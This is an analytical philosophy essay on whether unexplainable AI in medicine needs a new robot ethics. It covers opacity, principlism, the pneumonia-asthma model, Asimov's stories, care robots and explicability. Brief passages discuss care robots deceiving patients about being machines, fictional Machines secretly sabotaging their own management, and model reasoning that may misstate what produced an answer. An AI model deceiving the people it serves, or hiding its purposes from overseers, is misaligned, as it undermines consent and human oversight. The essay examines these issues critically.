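# Does unexplainable AI reasoning call for a new ethics of robots?

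## The claim and the concepts it depends on

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people should build, use and treat robots, and what rules the robots themselves should follow. Where machines take part in medical care, it overlaps with bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. Care robots include machines that help carers lift patients, robotic arms that help people eat, and Paro, a robot seal that keeps patients company. The debate also covers programs without a body that analyse scans or estimate a patient's risk of dying. Writers on the subject often count these as robots in a loose sense. The difficulty at issue comes from the software, whether or not it controls a physical machine.

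Much of that software comes from machine learning. Programmers supply examples instead of writing the rules themselves, and a training procedure adjusts numbers inside the program, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. The programmers understand the procedure but may not know which patterns in the data the finished program relies on.

In *The bioethics of coexistence with robots today and in the sci-fi future*, Károly (2024) concludes that bioethics has to consider a new ethics of robots because people cannot always tell why an AI arrived at a given solution or which exact sequence of steps it used.

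As an argument in premises, this comes to:

1. People cannot always explain an AI's outputs by the internal steps that produced them.
2. Existing ethics can guide or judge a decision only if someone can explain the decision in that way.
3. So AI calls for a new ethics.

Károly asserts the first line and the third but never states the second. Without something like it the conclusion does not follow, because a fact about machines cannot show that an ethics is inadequate unless we also say what that ethics needs from machines. Most of the dispute is about this missing line. People reject it if they think that the familiar principles of bioethics already cover unexplained decisions, or that a good record of results can stand in for an explanation. Those who want to add a single principle accept a weaker version, that the old principles are sound but nobody can apply them to a system that nobody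 understands. If doctors often cannot explain their own judgements by giving the internal steps that led to them, the second line is too strong, because it would count against ordinary medicine as well.

The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, since Károly claims only that people must consider a new ethics, not that they must adopt one. Elsewhere in the article, which reaches its view partly through science fiction, Károly writes that we need "to adapt existing ethical principles or create new ones", which are quite different proposals.

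### What it means for a system to be opaque

People call a system opaque for several unrelated reasons. Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them in 2016. The philosopher John Danaher described her three reasons, with a remedy for each, in *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016).

Secrecy is the simplest explanation for why an AI's reasoning goes unexplained. Companies conceal how their systems work to protect a valuable product or to stop people from gaming the results. Changes to secrecy law would fix this. Where full disclosure would do damage, independent auditors could inspect the system on the public's behalf, much as regulators now inspect medicines.

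A lack of expertise has the same effect on most people even when nothing is secret. If every developer published its source code, few patients could read it. Danaher's modest suggestions for addressing this are to teach coding in schools and to train journalists who can explain technical matters to everyone else.

The third source is the scale of learned models. A system trained on an enormous number of examples, each with thousands of properties, may produce useful outputs by rules that not even its builders can state. Neither law nor schooling helps with that. Danaher thinks the only solution is to redesign systems so that they do not depend on such mechanisms, and that it is rather late to do so.

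A hospital can meet all of these at once. The vendor keeps the model secret, the doctor could not read it anyway, and the vendor's own engineers cannot explain why it rated a particular patient as high risk. But only scale gives much support to the argument for a new ethics, since secrecy is a matter for legislators and ignorance of code is one for teachers. Károly conflates these problems at one point, when he worries that "we do not have access to its algorithm", which could describe a trade secret as easily as a learned model.

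*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell's scheme for sorting the causes of opacity without defining opacity itself. It treats her third kind of opacity as a variant of an older idea from the philosophy of science, which Humphreys (2009) defines in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

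The definition makes opacity relative, which matters for medicine. A model can be opaque to a patient and clear to an engineer, or opaque this year and clear after a year of study, so the claim that a system is opaque is incomplete unless it specifies to whom and when. *Transparent to whom?* makes a related point about accountability, that disclosure achieves nothing without an audience able to criticise what it receives. Machine learning makes that audience much smaller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a machine learning system will typically be opaque even to the expert.

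Second, the definition covers only the "epistemically relevant" elements, those that bear on whether someone is justified in believing the result, and people disagree about which those are. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. He also notes an old and unsettled question about whether users of scientific instruments need to know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. Someone who thinks microscope users don't need this knowledge may well think the same about users of a diagnostic program.

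A system is opaque in the ethically relevant sense when the people who need an explanation of its outputs cannot explain them, even if somebody can record every computation it performs. These people include the doctor who acts on an output, the patient affected by it, and the court that reviews it.

### A network small enough to follow

A very small neural network helps explain that last clause, which can seem paradoxical. It illustrates what can remain unexplained even when engineers can record everything a program does.

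Let x1 be 1 if a patient has a fever and 0 if not, and let x2 be 1 if the patient has a cough and 0 if not. The network computes two intermediate values and then an output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

The expression max(0, …) means "take the number in the brackets, or zero if it is negative". Many real networks consist mostly of units like this. With two yes/no inputs, there are only four possible patients.

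| x1 (fever) | x2 (cough) | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network detects when exactly one sign is present. h1 counts the signs, and h2 stays at zero until both are present. The output then subtracts twice h2, which cancels the count of two. The idea "exactly one" describes what the weights do together and isn't contained in any single weight.

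For a patient with both signs, a trace (a complete record of the computations) reads as follows: 1 + 1 = 2, keep 2; 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, keep 1; 2 − 2·1 = 0. Every line is correct, but the trace would do little to help a doctor understand why the patient scored 0. The useful answer is that the network responds only when exactly one sign is present, and this patient has two. That answer still gives no medical reason why one sign should matter more than two. A person can therefore have the trace without knowing the rule, or have both without knowing what justifies the rule.

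In a network with millions of weights, the trace is still available. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, a 2020 essay on the Blog of the APA, notes that engineers can take snapshots of a program's memory and step through its code line by line. It adds that nobody can read the logic of the trained layers this directly, so people have to approximate or guess at it, for instance by feeding an image recogniser blank pictures. A large network may have no description as short as "exactly one sign is present", and if it has one, somebody still has to find it. Checking every case, as the table does, quickly becomes impossible, since 46 yes/no inputs give 2^46 possible patients, about 70 trillion. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the same problem in physics, where a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would leave its owner with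 "a mountain of computer tape" and no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

Károly's reason therefore has two parts. He says that it is unclear which exact sequences an AI has used, and that it is unclear why it reached its solution. The first claim is usually false for anyone with full access to the system, and Károly himself describes teams of IT specialists who search log files "documenting all the steps of the machine". The second still holds, because log files by themselves do little to help people understand why the system reached its solution. So the first premise of the argument is strongest as a claim about explainability, the degree to which people can account for a system's outputs in terms they understand.

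### The four principles and how people apply them

The "existing ethics" in the second premise is, in medicine, mostly the approach that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress introduced in the late 1970s in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook now in its eighth edition. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Principlism in Biomedical Ethics* (2021), they were looking for principles that most ethicists could accept, because arguments between rival moral theories sometimes ended in stalemate. Philosophers call the approach principlism. Beauchamp gives short definitions of its four principles, to which it is easy to attach cases:

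- Respect for autonomy means respect for the decision-making capacities of autonomous persons. A surgeon who accepts a competent adult's refusal of an operation follows it.
- Non-maleficence means avoiding the causation of harm. It forbids a doctor to prescribe penicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe allergy to it.
- Beneficence covers providing benefits and weighing them against risks and costs. It is why a doctor offers a vaccine that has mild side effects.
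- Justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs. A transplant service that gives livers to patients by medical need, and ignores their wealth, acts on it.

Stated this broadly, the principles settle few cases, so bioethicists also specify and balance them. Specification turns a general principle into a more definite rule for a kind of case. For planned surgery, "respect autonomy" becomes "obtain the consent of a competent adult after telling her the main risks and the alternatives". Balancing means deciding which principle should prevail when two conflict. Suppose a patient with infectious tuberculosis refuses to stay in isolation. Respect for autonomy favours letting him leave, while non-maleficence towards the people he might infect favours keeping him there. Someone has to judge which consideration is weightier, given how infectious he is and how long the isolation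 would last. Such judgements are needed because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, the four principles bind only prima facie, meaning that each can give way to another, and they have no fixed ranking.

Philosophers disagree about how well this works. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, presents specification as a widely adopted response to two problems, the indeterminacy of abstract principles and the limits of balancing and deduction. *Principlism's Balancing Act* is more critical, and argues that principlism will have no adequate solution to specifying or balancing until it adopts some account of human well-being. Beauchamp does not see the openness of principles as a defect. He writes that people have to take responsibility for how they apply principles to a case because rules "are not always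 available to do this work for us".

Bioethical principles are general enough to apply to nearly any medical decision, so they also apply to decisions involving opaque AI. This makes the claim that bioethics already covers opaque AI both easier to defend and less interesting than it first appears. A hospital wants to know whether the principles give a definite answer about a particular model, and how much new judgement someone must add to reach one.

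### The pneumonia model

Writers on medical AI return most often to a case from the mid-1990s, when a large project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reworks one of its datasets.

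The most accurate models in the original study were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature of a patient a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived, not the share of patients it classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On the second dataset the networks led by only about 0.02.

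The researchers were also testing a less accurate method that produces readable rules. It learned from one of the datasets that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using the rule to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous, because asthmatic patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

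The rule-based system displayed the rule that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers inferred, very plausibly, that neural networks trained on the same data had learned it too. Retellings tend to present this inference as fact, though nobody saw the rule in the network. The researchers also knew several ways to fix this one problem in a network, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might now recommend sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

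Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with an interpretable model, one simple enough in form for people to follow how it reaches an output. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and recorded 46 features of each. The model adds up separate contributions:

risk score = baseline + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_j is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each f_ij is a heat map for a pair of features. There were 56 in total, few enough for a doctor to look at them all. The score is in log odds, so one extra point multiplies a patient's odds of dying by about 2.7. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and so recovered most of the advantage that the neural networks had shown on those data. It also found the asthma pattern again, in a term that an expert can delete or redraw. Chronic lung disease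 and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original study had not recognised. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care. These findings give some basis for the worry about other hidden errors, though no one has shown that the old networks had learned these two patterns.

A full trace of the neural network would not have changed this. Readable rules did help, but no one could tell from the asthma rule alone that it was mistaken. Someone had to know how lungs work and where the hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients, and the model's internal steps include neither fact.

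The case also challenges the second premise. Caruana and colleagues describe the choice of readable models as an effort to "do no harm", which is non-maleficence. In effect, they specified that principle as a rule against using a model on patients if nobody can look for its errors. They needed neither a new ethics nor an explanation of the network to do so. But beneficence could have supported using the network, since a model that ranks patients much better might save more of them, and on one dataset the researchers accepted an AUC 0.09 lower by choosing a readable model. They had to balance the two principles, and nobody found out whether they did so correctly, because the networks never went to a clinical trial.

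### What would count as a new ethics

The phrase "new ethics" can mean at least four things, and the pneumonia project helps to tell them apart. Someone who says that it called for a new ethics might want:

- a new moral theory or field of study, on the ground that ideas such as negligence and care assume a decision-maker with reasons, and a network has none;
- a new principle alongside the old four, such as the principle of explicability that Luciano Floridi and colleagues have proposed, so that using an inexplicable model is a wrong in its own right;
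- the old principles specified for a new kind of case, as the researchers did with "do no harm";
- new rules or institutions with no new moral norm behind them, for instance a regulator that tests risk models before hospitals may buy them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the similar question of whether our present conceptual schemes must adapt to autonomous robots or whether technical adjustments will do. How strong the missing premise must be depends on the answer. A new theory requires a nearly full-strength premise, that existing ethics fails where explanation fails. A new principle requires less, perhaps only that the four existing principles leave out something morally important. Specification requires only that general principles always need more detail when a new kind of case turns up. New institutions require hardly any premise about ethics, because a legislature can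 create an inspectorate to enforce norms that everyone already holds. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because one side defends specification or new institutions while the other attacks the proposal for a new theory.

"Ethics of robots" is also ambiguous about whom the ethics is for. It can mean guidance for designers, hospitals, doctors and regulators, or rules that designers would build into the machine, a project philosophers call machine ethics. Károly includes both. He wants people to oversee the development of source code, and he also lists principles for care robots that "should be implanted into them by developers".

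Opacity affects these projects differently. A hospital can obey the rule "do not use a model you cannot check" by declining to use the model, however obscure it is. A rule inside a learned system is harder to verify, because there may be no line of code that corresponds to it. The Blog of the APA essay proposes training ethical goals into a neural network along with its other goals, and acknowledges that if this succeeded, we would still not know why the system works or what the trained logic is doing. To confirm that such a robot had a principle against harming patients, we would have to watch how it behaved.

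## The case for a new ethics of robots

Károly begins with what machines already do in medicine. NeuroMate, a surgical robot approved in 1999, helps surgeons take brain biopsies with an accuracy of 0.05 mm. Other systems look for signs of disease in scans, smart watches call for help when the wearer is in danger, and chatbots offer psychotherapy. Bioethics has mostly studied how physicians and patients should treat each other. As robots take on parts of the physician's role, Károly argues, the field must also study how robots and patients should treat each other.

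A patient can ask her doctor why he suspects cancer, what evidence he has, and whether it could mean something else. Citing a 2020 book by Perihan Elif Ekmekci and Berna Arda, Károly says that nobody can question an AI about its inferences in this way. He expects this to get worse as machines become faster and more complex, because their recommendations "may become completely alien and incomprehensible to us". It also becomes harder to say who is to blame when something goes wrong, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. He concludes that we have to rethink the ethics.

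The claim that robots are taking over the physician's role covers very different machines. A robot that holds a needle where the surgeon planned takes over some of her manual skill but little of her judgement, and she can still tell the patient why the needle went there. *Why care resists coding* distinguishes three kinds of care that involve AI. In AI-assisted care, clinicians use AI but still answer for interpreting its results and communicating them. In AI-mediated care, AI structures or filters communication between clinician and patient. In AI-substitutive care, AI replaces part of the work that people do with patients directly. Only AI-substitutive care clearly deprives the patient of someone to question. Károly's robot therapist falls into this category, but his surgical robots mostly don't.

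Károly's claim about questioning is also out of date, because patients can now ask a chatbot why it recommends a test and get a fluent answer. The reasons it gives may not match whatever produced the recommendation, so Károly could restate his point to say that people can question the machine but don't know whether to believe its explanation.

His phrase "alien intelligence" comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was describing the chess champion Garry Kasparov's reaction to Deep Blue. Kasparov found ordinary chess computers predictable but saw something stranger in this one. But engineers had designed Deep Blue's search method and most of its rules for judging positions, so it was not a learned black box. Its play seemed alien to Kasparov because he saw only the moves, while the people who built it understood it fairly well.

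### What Asimov's stories can support

Much of Károly's evidence that machines think differently from us comes from fiction. In Isaac Asimov's "Liar!", from the 1950 collection *I, Robot*, developers build a robot, RB-34, that can read minds, though nobody knows how. It falsely tells the scientist Dr Calvin that a colleague is in love with her, and another colleague, Bogert, that he will soon get his boss's job. Calvin eventually works out why it lied. Asimov's First Law forbids robots to injure a human being or to allow one to come to harm through inaction, and RB-34 counted hurt feelings as harm. When Calvin asks it whether it is better to lie or to tell a hurtful truth, it breaks down.

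Károly rightly treats the story as an example of rules that conflict logically, but it doesn't help his case about opacity. Calvin never learns how RB-34 reads minds, yet she can explain its lies because she knows its rule and what the robot knew about the people around it. The fault was in the rule, because its writers had not decided whether disappointment counts as harm. A complete record of the robot's computations would not have settled that question.

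"The Evitable Conflict" suits Károly's argument better. In this story, Machines run the world economy and deliberately cause small faults in their own management to spare humanity greater evils. Károly writes "the black box" in brackets at this point in his summary. The hidden reasoning matters here because people have handed over control to systems whose purposes they can't see. Even so, the passage he quotes from the story says humanity was always at the mercy of "economic and sociological forces it did not understand". What is new is that the Machines understand those forces and use them to govern. People would have much the same complaint about a committee of economists who explained every decision clearly but whom nobody could remove.

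A third Asimov story, "Reason", weakens Károly's case. He offers its robot, Cutie, as an example of a robot with its own picture of the world. Cutie refuses to believe that Earth exists, but it keeps an energy beam aimed perfectly at Earth through an electromagnetic storm because it thinks its Master wants this. Cutie's reasoning is wrong, but it isn't hidden, since Cutie explains its beliefs to anyone who will listen. Because Cutie does its job perfectly despite this faulty reasoning, the story gives more support to judging machines by their results.

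Stories can show that a rule has a reading its writers missed, as a lawyer's hypothetical case can. "Liar!" does this for "harm", and a designer of care robots could learn from it. But stories can't show that real machines will think in alien ways, because the author decided that they would. Károly comes close to admitting this when he calls the difference between machines and people "a kind of a self-evident assumption" of science fiction. Yet he concludes from the stories that robots live in their own paradigms, treating the genre's assumption as a finding. He also borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a supercomputer told to make paper clips uses people as raw material. The danger comes from giving the machine that goal, which everyone knows, so access to the black box, the safeguard Károly recommends, would help only if people looked in time and could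 still stop the machine.

### A stronger version of the argument

Other writers reach similar conclusions without relying on fiction. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on human society and bioethics*, Tai (2020) argues that the 18th-century industrial revolution changed society enormously without directly complicating human relationships, whereas AI changes how people relate to one another. He therefore calls for new principles of AI bioethics for the technology to follow. In a passage that Károly quotes, Tai adds that bioethics normally deals with relationships within natural existence but now has to deal with something artificial.

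Taken literally, the contrast between natural and artificial is hard to defend, because some of the earliest problems in bioethics concerned kidney dialysis machines and ventilators. But the history of ventilators also partly supports Tai's argument. Once a ventilator could keep oxygen flowing to a body whose brain had stopped working, doctors had to decide whether such a patient was still alive, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed a new criterion of death. A machine had led people to revise one of the most basic concepts in medicine, though they did so without a new moral theory. Bioethicists now apply the same four principles to ventilators as to any other treatment.

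Arnold (2021), in *Teasing out Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, instead locates the novelty in what kinds of things take part in care. He writes that AI creates an "ontologically distinct situation from prior care models". AI can take part as a dependent, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous agent. This answers the objection about ventilators, since a ventilator doesn't make recommendations. A program that recommends switching the ventilator off affects what the doctor believes and what the family hears, and it is neither a doctor nor a simple instrument.

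New norms may also emerge without anyone intending to create them. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* suggests that machine learning can change what counts as good medical practice by changing how professionals observe patients and acquire knowledge. Suppose a hospital has a program read every scan first. After some years, "a careful radiologist" might come to mean one who knows when to overrule the program. This would be a change in professional ethics, though the new norm would not necessarily be a good one.

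Put together, these arguments give Károly a better case than his own:

1. Medical ethics relies on whoever shapes a decision being able to give reasons for it and to answer for it.
2. Some AI systems shape decisions and can do neither reliably.
3. Earlier instruments did not shape decisions in this way, and the people who did could give reasons and answer for them.
4. So medical ethics needs norms written for these systems.

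This version includes what Károly left out, a first line about what ethics requires of the participants in a decision. Its third line is open to challenge, since it is unclear how well doctors can explain their own judgements. The conclusion is modest, because a hospital could satisfy it by requiring a named clinician to review every recommendation and be ready to defend it to the patient. That would be a new norm, but most bioethicists would see it as an ordinary application of principles they already accept.

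### Ethics of Techno-care

The most developed proposal for a separate ethics concerns robots that look and behave like people. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (Tamir, 2025) argues that four existing frameworks are each inadequate for these machines. AI ethics has principles to protect humanity in general but too little about the individual patient. In roboethics, the code of conduct for people who develop and deploy robots, "autonomy" mostly means the robot's independence from its operators, but the patient's autonomy is what needs protection. Bioethics protects the patient but is poorly suited to judging how engineers design a machine. Ethics of care, a moral theory based on relationships and responsiveness to need, assumes a carer who can feel and reciprocate.

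Tamir's argument centres on deception. A humanoid carer works partly because it seems human, which encourages a lonely or confused patient to trust it and cooperate. But informed consent requires the patient to know that it is a machine. If she fully understands this, the illusion may stop working, and if she doesn't, her consent is doubtful. Bioethics has a rule for consent, but Tamir thinks it offers no good way to apply that rule to a technology whose benefit depends on an illusion.

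Tamir's answer is a framework called Ethics of Techno-care, which has seven elements. For each element, the table's right-hand column gives the closest norm that people already accept. Tamir does not name all of these norms.

| Element | What it asks for | Closest existing norm |
|---|---|---|
| Care-sensitive design | Attentive, dignified behaviour, such as a robot that turns its head away while a patient undresses | Ethics of care; respect for dignity |
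| Minimally necessary deception | Illusion only as far as the patient's wellbeing requires | Rules on placebos and well-meant lies |
| Transparency | The patient knows that the carer is a machine, what it does and where its limits are | Informed consent |
| Privacy | The robot collects only the data it needs for care | Confidentiality |
| Autonomy | Consent from the patient or a surrogate, and limits on the robot's independence | Respect for autonomy |
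| Responsibility | Developers and deployers answer for harm | Professional and product liability |
| Cultural sensitivity | Faces and expressions that suit patients from different backgrounds | Justice |

Most of this framework spells out older ethics in more detail. Tamir also describes it as derivative, woven together from elements of the four older frameworks. The rule about deception is the most distinctive element, because it permits something that ethics of care rules out. Yet people who look after relatives with dementia already have to decide whether to correct a comforting false belief, and doctors have long argued about placebos, so robots make an old problem more common and build it into a product.

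Tamir's proposal does not rest on opacity. Tamir lists explainability among the AI ethics principles that should govern how engineers build the robots, but says little more about it. The "transparency" in the table means that the patient knows what is caring for her. Even if engineers could explain a robot's every output, the robot would still deceive a patient who took it for a person. Better explanations also would not have addressed the problems James Wright found at a Japanese nursing home that was trying out care robots. According to Tamir's summary, the robots saved no labour, and tasks that involved interacting with them replaced social tasks with residents. Someone could therefore accept Techno-care's argument for new guidance on care robots while rejecting Károly's reason for wanting it.

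### Whether the problem is new

Philosophers of computing had a similar argument decades ago. In the 1970s Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics, noticed that problems in his course often became harder when computers were involved, and that some seemed entirely new. He later argued that certain moral problems are unique to computing, citing as evidence that people could find no satisfactory analogue for them elsewhere and so could not simply extend an old rule. Deborah Johnson, his colleague in the 1970s, disagreed. She held that computers produce new species of old moral problems, such as those about property, privacy and power.

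James Moor proposed a more practical approach in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). Computers let people do new things, and often no rule covers them or the existing rules fit badly. Moor called this a policy vacuum. Sometimes a conceptual muddle underlies it. For instance, to decide whether the law should protect a program, people first have to decide whether it is more like an idea or a machine.

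Moor also thought that computing raises special problems because its operations are mostly invisible. One kind of invisibility, very close to Károly's concern, is that a person can understand a program without understanding the calculations it carries out. His example was the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which took computers more than a thousand hours and which no one could check by hand. So opacity was already a recognised topic in computer ethics in 1985. But Moor had in mind programs that somebody had written and could read. With a learned model, people may not understand the rule or the calculation, and the problem of not understanding the rule has grown since then.

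Moor's test gives a fairly clear result for opaque medical AI. The pneumonia researchers faced a policy vacuum because no rule specified how well they had to understand a model before using it on patients, but they already had the principle they needed to write such a rule.

Maner's test is harder to apply. A dog trained to detect cancer by smell gives a verdict on an individual patient, but nobody knows exactly what it responds to, and nobody can ask it. A clinic could still test the dog on samples from patients with known diagnoses and confirm its alerts by biopsy. The dog looks like a satisfactory analogue for an opaque diagnostic program, but the comparison fails on scale. A dog works in one place, while a thousand hospitals can run identical copies of one model, so a hidden error like the asthma rule could harm patients in all of them at once.

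Johnson could accept this difference and call opaque AI a new species of an old problem, relying on a source you can't question. Maner could reply that the difference in scale is so large that the analogy fails. No fixed point marks where a difference of degree makes a problem unique, so their dispute may not have an answer. Moor's question has one, because people can look for the missing rule and try to write it. Here the rules would probably cover monitoring models after release, sharing reports of errors between hospitals, and withdrawing every copy of a faulty model. Regulators already have similar rules for drugs.

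A different doubt is whether robots should have a special list of values. Tasioulas, in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, sees no reason to assume in advance that only some human values apply to robots. He asks why one well-known list leaves out charity or respect for the natural environment. If he is right, a separate ethics of robots risks being narrower than the ethics it replaces.

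### Károly's own remedy

Károly argues that robots call for a new ethics, but his proposal is much more modest. He keeps the four principles of bioethics for care robots and adds a fifth, explainability, without changing the theory behind the original four. He takes explainability from Floridi and colleagues' principle of explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it.

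Károly's solution is also hard to reconcile with the problem he describes. If machine reasoning becomes completely incomprehensible to us, the most advanced systems won't be able to satisfy a principle that requires explanations, so the principle will in practice ban them. Perhaps Károly would accept that, but he doesn't say so, and he calls robots very beneficial to healthcare. If engineers can make the systems explainable, his prediction about alien reasoning was too strong. He could resolve this by interpreting the principle as requiring designers to stop before their systems become incomprehensible. That position would be coherent, but he would still need to say how much medical benefit patients should give up for it.

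Beyond adding a principle, he demands that the source code, which he wants people to oversee, contain mechanisms that stop robots from violating human values.

### Building "do no harm" into a machine

Károly supports this demand with a quotation from *Designing robots that do no harm*, by Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), but he changes "for" to "of". They argue that non-maleficence belongs in the ethics *for* healthcare robots, meaning the rules that the robots themselves should follow. They reserve the phrase "ethics *of* robots" for guidance to people. Károly's misquotation loses this distinction, on which their article depends.

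Hutler and colleagues begin their argument with the duties of doctors. Under their Partnership Principle, a person may not work with an autonomous robot unless she knows or reasonably believes that it will not violate her own moral and legal obligations. A surgeon must not harm patients carelessly, so she must not delegate an operation to a robot that might. They don't treat the principle as universal, and allow that it may not cover a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe. In medicine, it extends an old duty to the use of opaque machines. The surgeon needs a reasonable belief about how the robot will behave, which she might get from an explanation of its reasoning or from a long record of careful tests.

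Before designers can build "do no harm" into a robot, they must decide which harms it is responsible for preventing. An eldercare robot that can't climb stairs can't catch someone who falls on the second floor, but perhaps it should call an ambulance if it can detect the fall. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has caused the resulting infection, even though it only failed to act. The robot must also distinguish acceptable injuries, such as an incision made as part of treatment, from unacceptable ones, such as a nicked artery. Some trade-offs, such as how much privacy to give up for facial recognition, are political, and Hutler and colleagues want democratic institutions to settle them.

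Part of their technical answer is a "harm ontology", a structured catalogue of how things can hurt people. One of the team is building it as a knowledge graph, which links objects to their dangerous features and those features to the vulnerabilities of particular people. For example, the graph might link a small bead to choking, and choking to young children. A robot that saw a bead near a toddler could then infer a danger that it would not infer for an adult. People can read and correct these links, but the robot relies on computer vision to recognise the bead and the toddler, and today that usually means a learned model. If the vision system mistakes the bead for a pattern on the carpet, the robot will miss the danger even if every readable step that follows is correct.

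Robohub's *Ethical robots* describes an approach with a similar structure. The robot generates its possible next actions, tests each one in an internal model of itself and its surroundings, and blocks those it predicts are unsafe. The author argues that engineers could extend this design so that the robot also predicts which action would minimise harm to a nearby person. An inspector could then find the place in the program where the moral check happens. The design comes close to what Károly asks for, although the author doubts that a robot with a few of Asimov's laws would satisfy a moral philosopher. One reason for this doubt, given by Tasioulas, is that it is unclear whether a robot bodyguard breaks the First Law when it injures an assassin to protect an innocent person.

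Hutler and colleagues also provide the best argument that robots need moral rules with different content from ours. Today's robots are "semi-autonomous", able to act alone in some respects but without the judgement of an adult. Hutler and colleagues compare them with search-and-rescue dogs, which handlers can train to follow simple stand-ins for moral judgements but should not trust to decide whom to sacrifice. A human nurse may sometimes be right to challenge a patient's decision because the patient isn't thinking freely, but we may not want a robot to do this at all. So copying human morality into robots would be a mistake, and Hutler and colleagues write that people must rethink its structure and content for them. This argument supports something like a new ethics, but it is based on what robots are unable to do, so it would apply equally to a robot whose program anyone could read.

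They introduce explanation near the end of their article, as an extra requirement that makes all the other problems harder. They suggest that a physiotherapy robot should avoid breaking a patient's bone and should also be able to explain, at least to a technician, that it was avoiding that harm. If it does hurt someone, people could then check that the injury was an accident and not something its design allowed.

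Károly's demand about source code is harder to meet for systems that learn most of their behaviour, such as large language models, because they have no line of code that a programmer could edit to read "respect autonomy". Developers who want a model to follow moral principles therefore now write the principles in ordinary language and train the model on them.

Anthropic published one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers train it on the revisions. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgements provide the reward for further training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. Most of it explains why Anthropic wants certain behaviour, and it contains only a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI has a comparable document,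 the Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. OpenAI has also trained reasoning models on the text of its safety policies, so that they work through the relevant policy in writing before they answer.

With these methods, anyone can read the published principles and object to them, whereas most hospitals cannot do the same with the values in a commercial risk model. Developers can also inspect the training examples and the reasoning that a model writes out, although that reasoning may be an incomplete account of what produced the answer. How the principles lead to the model's behaviour remains as obscure as in other learned systems. A hospital can read a constitution to learn what the developer was aiming for, but it would still have to test the model on cases where patients refuse treatment to find out whether the model respects their refusal.

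## The case for adding a fifth principle to bioethics

The fifth principle that Károly proposes for care robots comes from the AI4People committee, chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In 2018 the committee set out to advise European policymakers on AI in general rather than medicine specifically, including the use of AI in decisions about parole and credit. Many organisations had already published ethical principles for AI, and Floridi and his colleague Josh Cowls worried that this would lead to a "market for principles", where people could choose the list they found most appealing. So the committee compared existing lists instead of starting afresh. It published the result in *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), and *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) explained the comparison further.

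They concluded that the four principles of bioethics suit AI surprisingly well but leave something out. They called the missing principle explicability.

### Six lists and what was left over

The six documents date from 2017 and 2018. They came from a conference at Asilomar in California, the University of Montreal, the engineering association IEEE, an ethics group that advises the European Commission (the EGE), a committee of the UK House of Lords, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups. Floridi and Cowls required each document to be recent, to come from a reputable body and to concern AI's impact on society as a whole. The last condition excluded guidelines for single fields, including medicine.

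Both articles count 47 principles. Ursin and colleagues (2021) give 49, which is probably a mistake. Floridi and Cowls describe leaving out five Asilomar principles about research and five Partnership tenets about the organisation's own objectives, and the remaining principles add up to 47.

| Document | Principles counted | Words that became "explicability" |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | 18 of 23 | transparency |
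| Montreal | 7 | neither article quotes any |
| IEEE | 5 | transparency, accountability |
| EGE | 9 | accountability (2018 article), transparency (2019 article) |
| House of Lords | 5 | intelligibility |
| Partnership on AI | 3 of 8 | "understandable and interpretable" |

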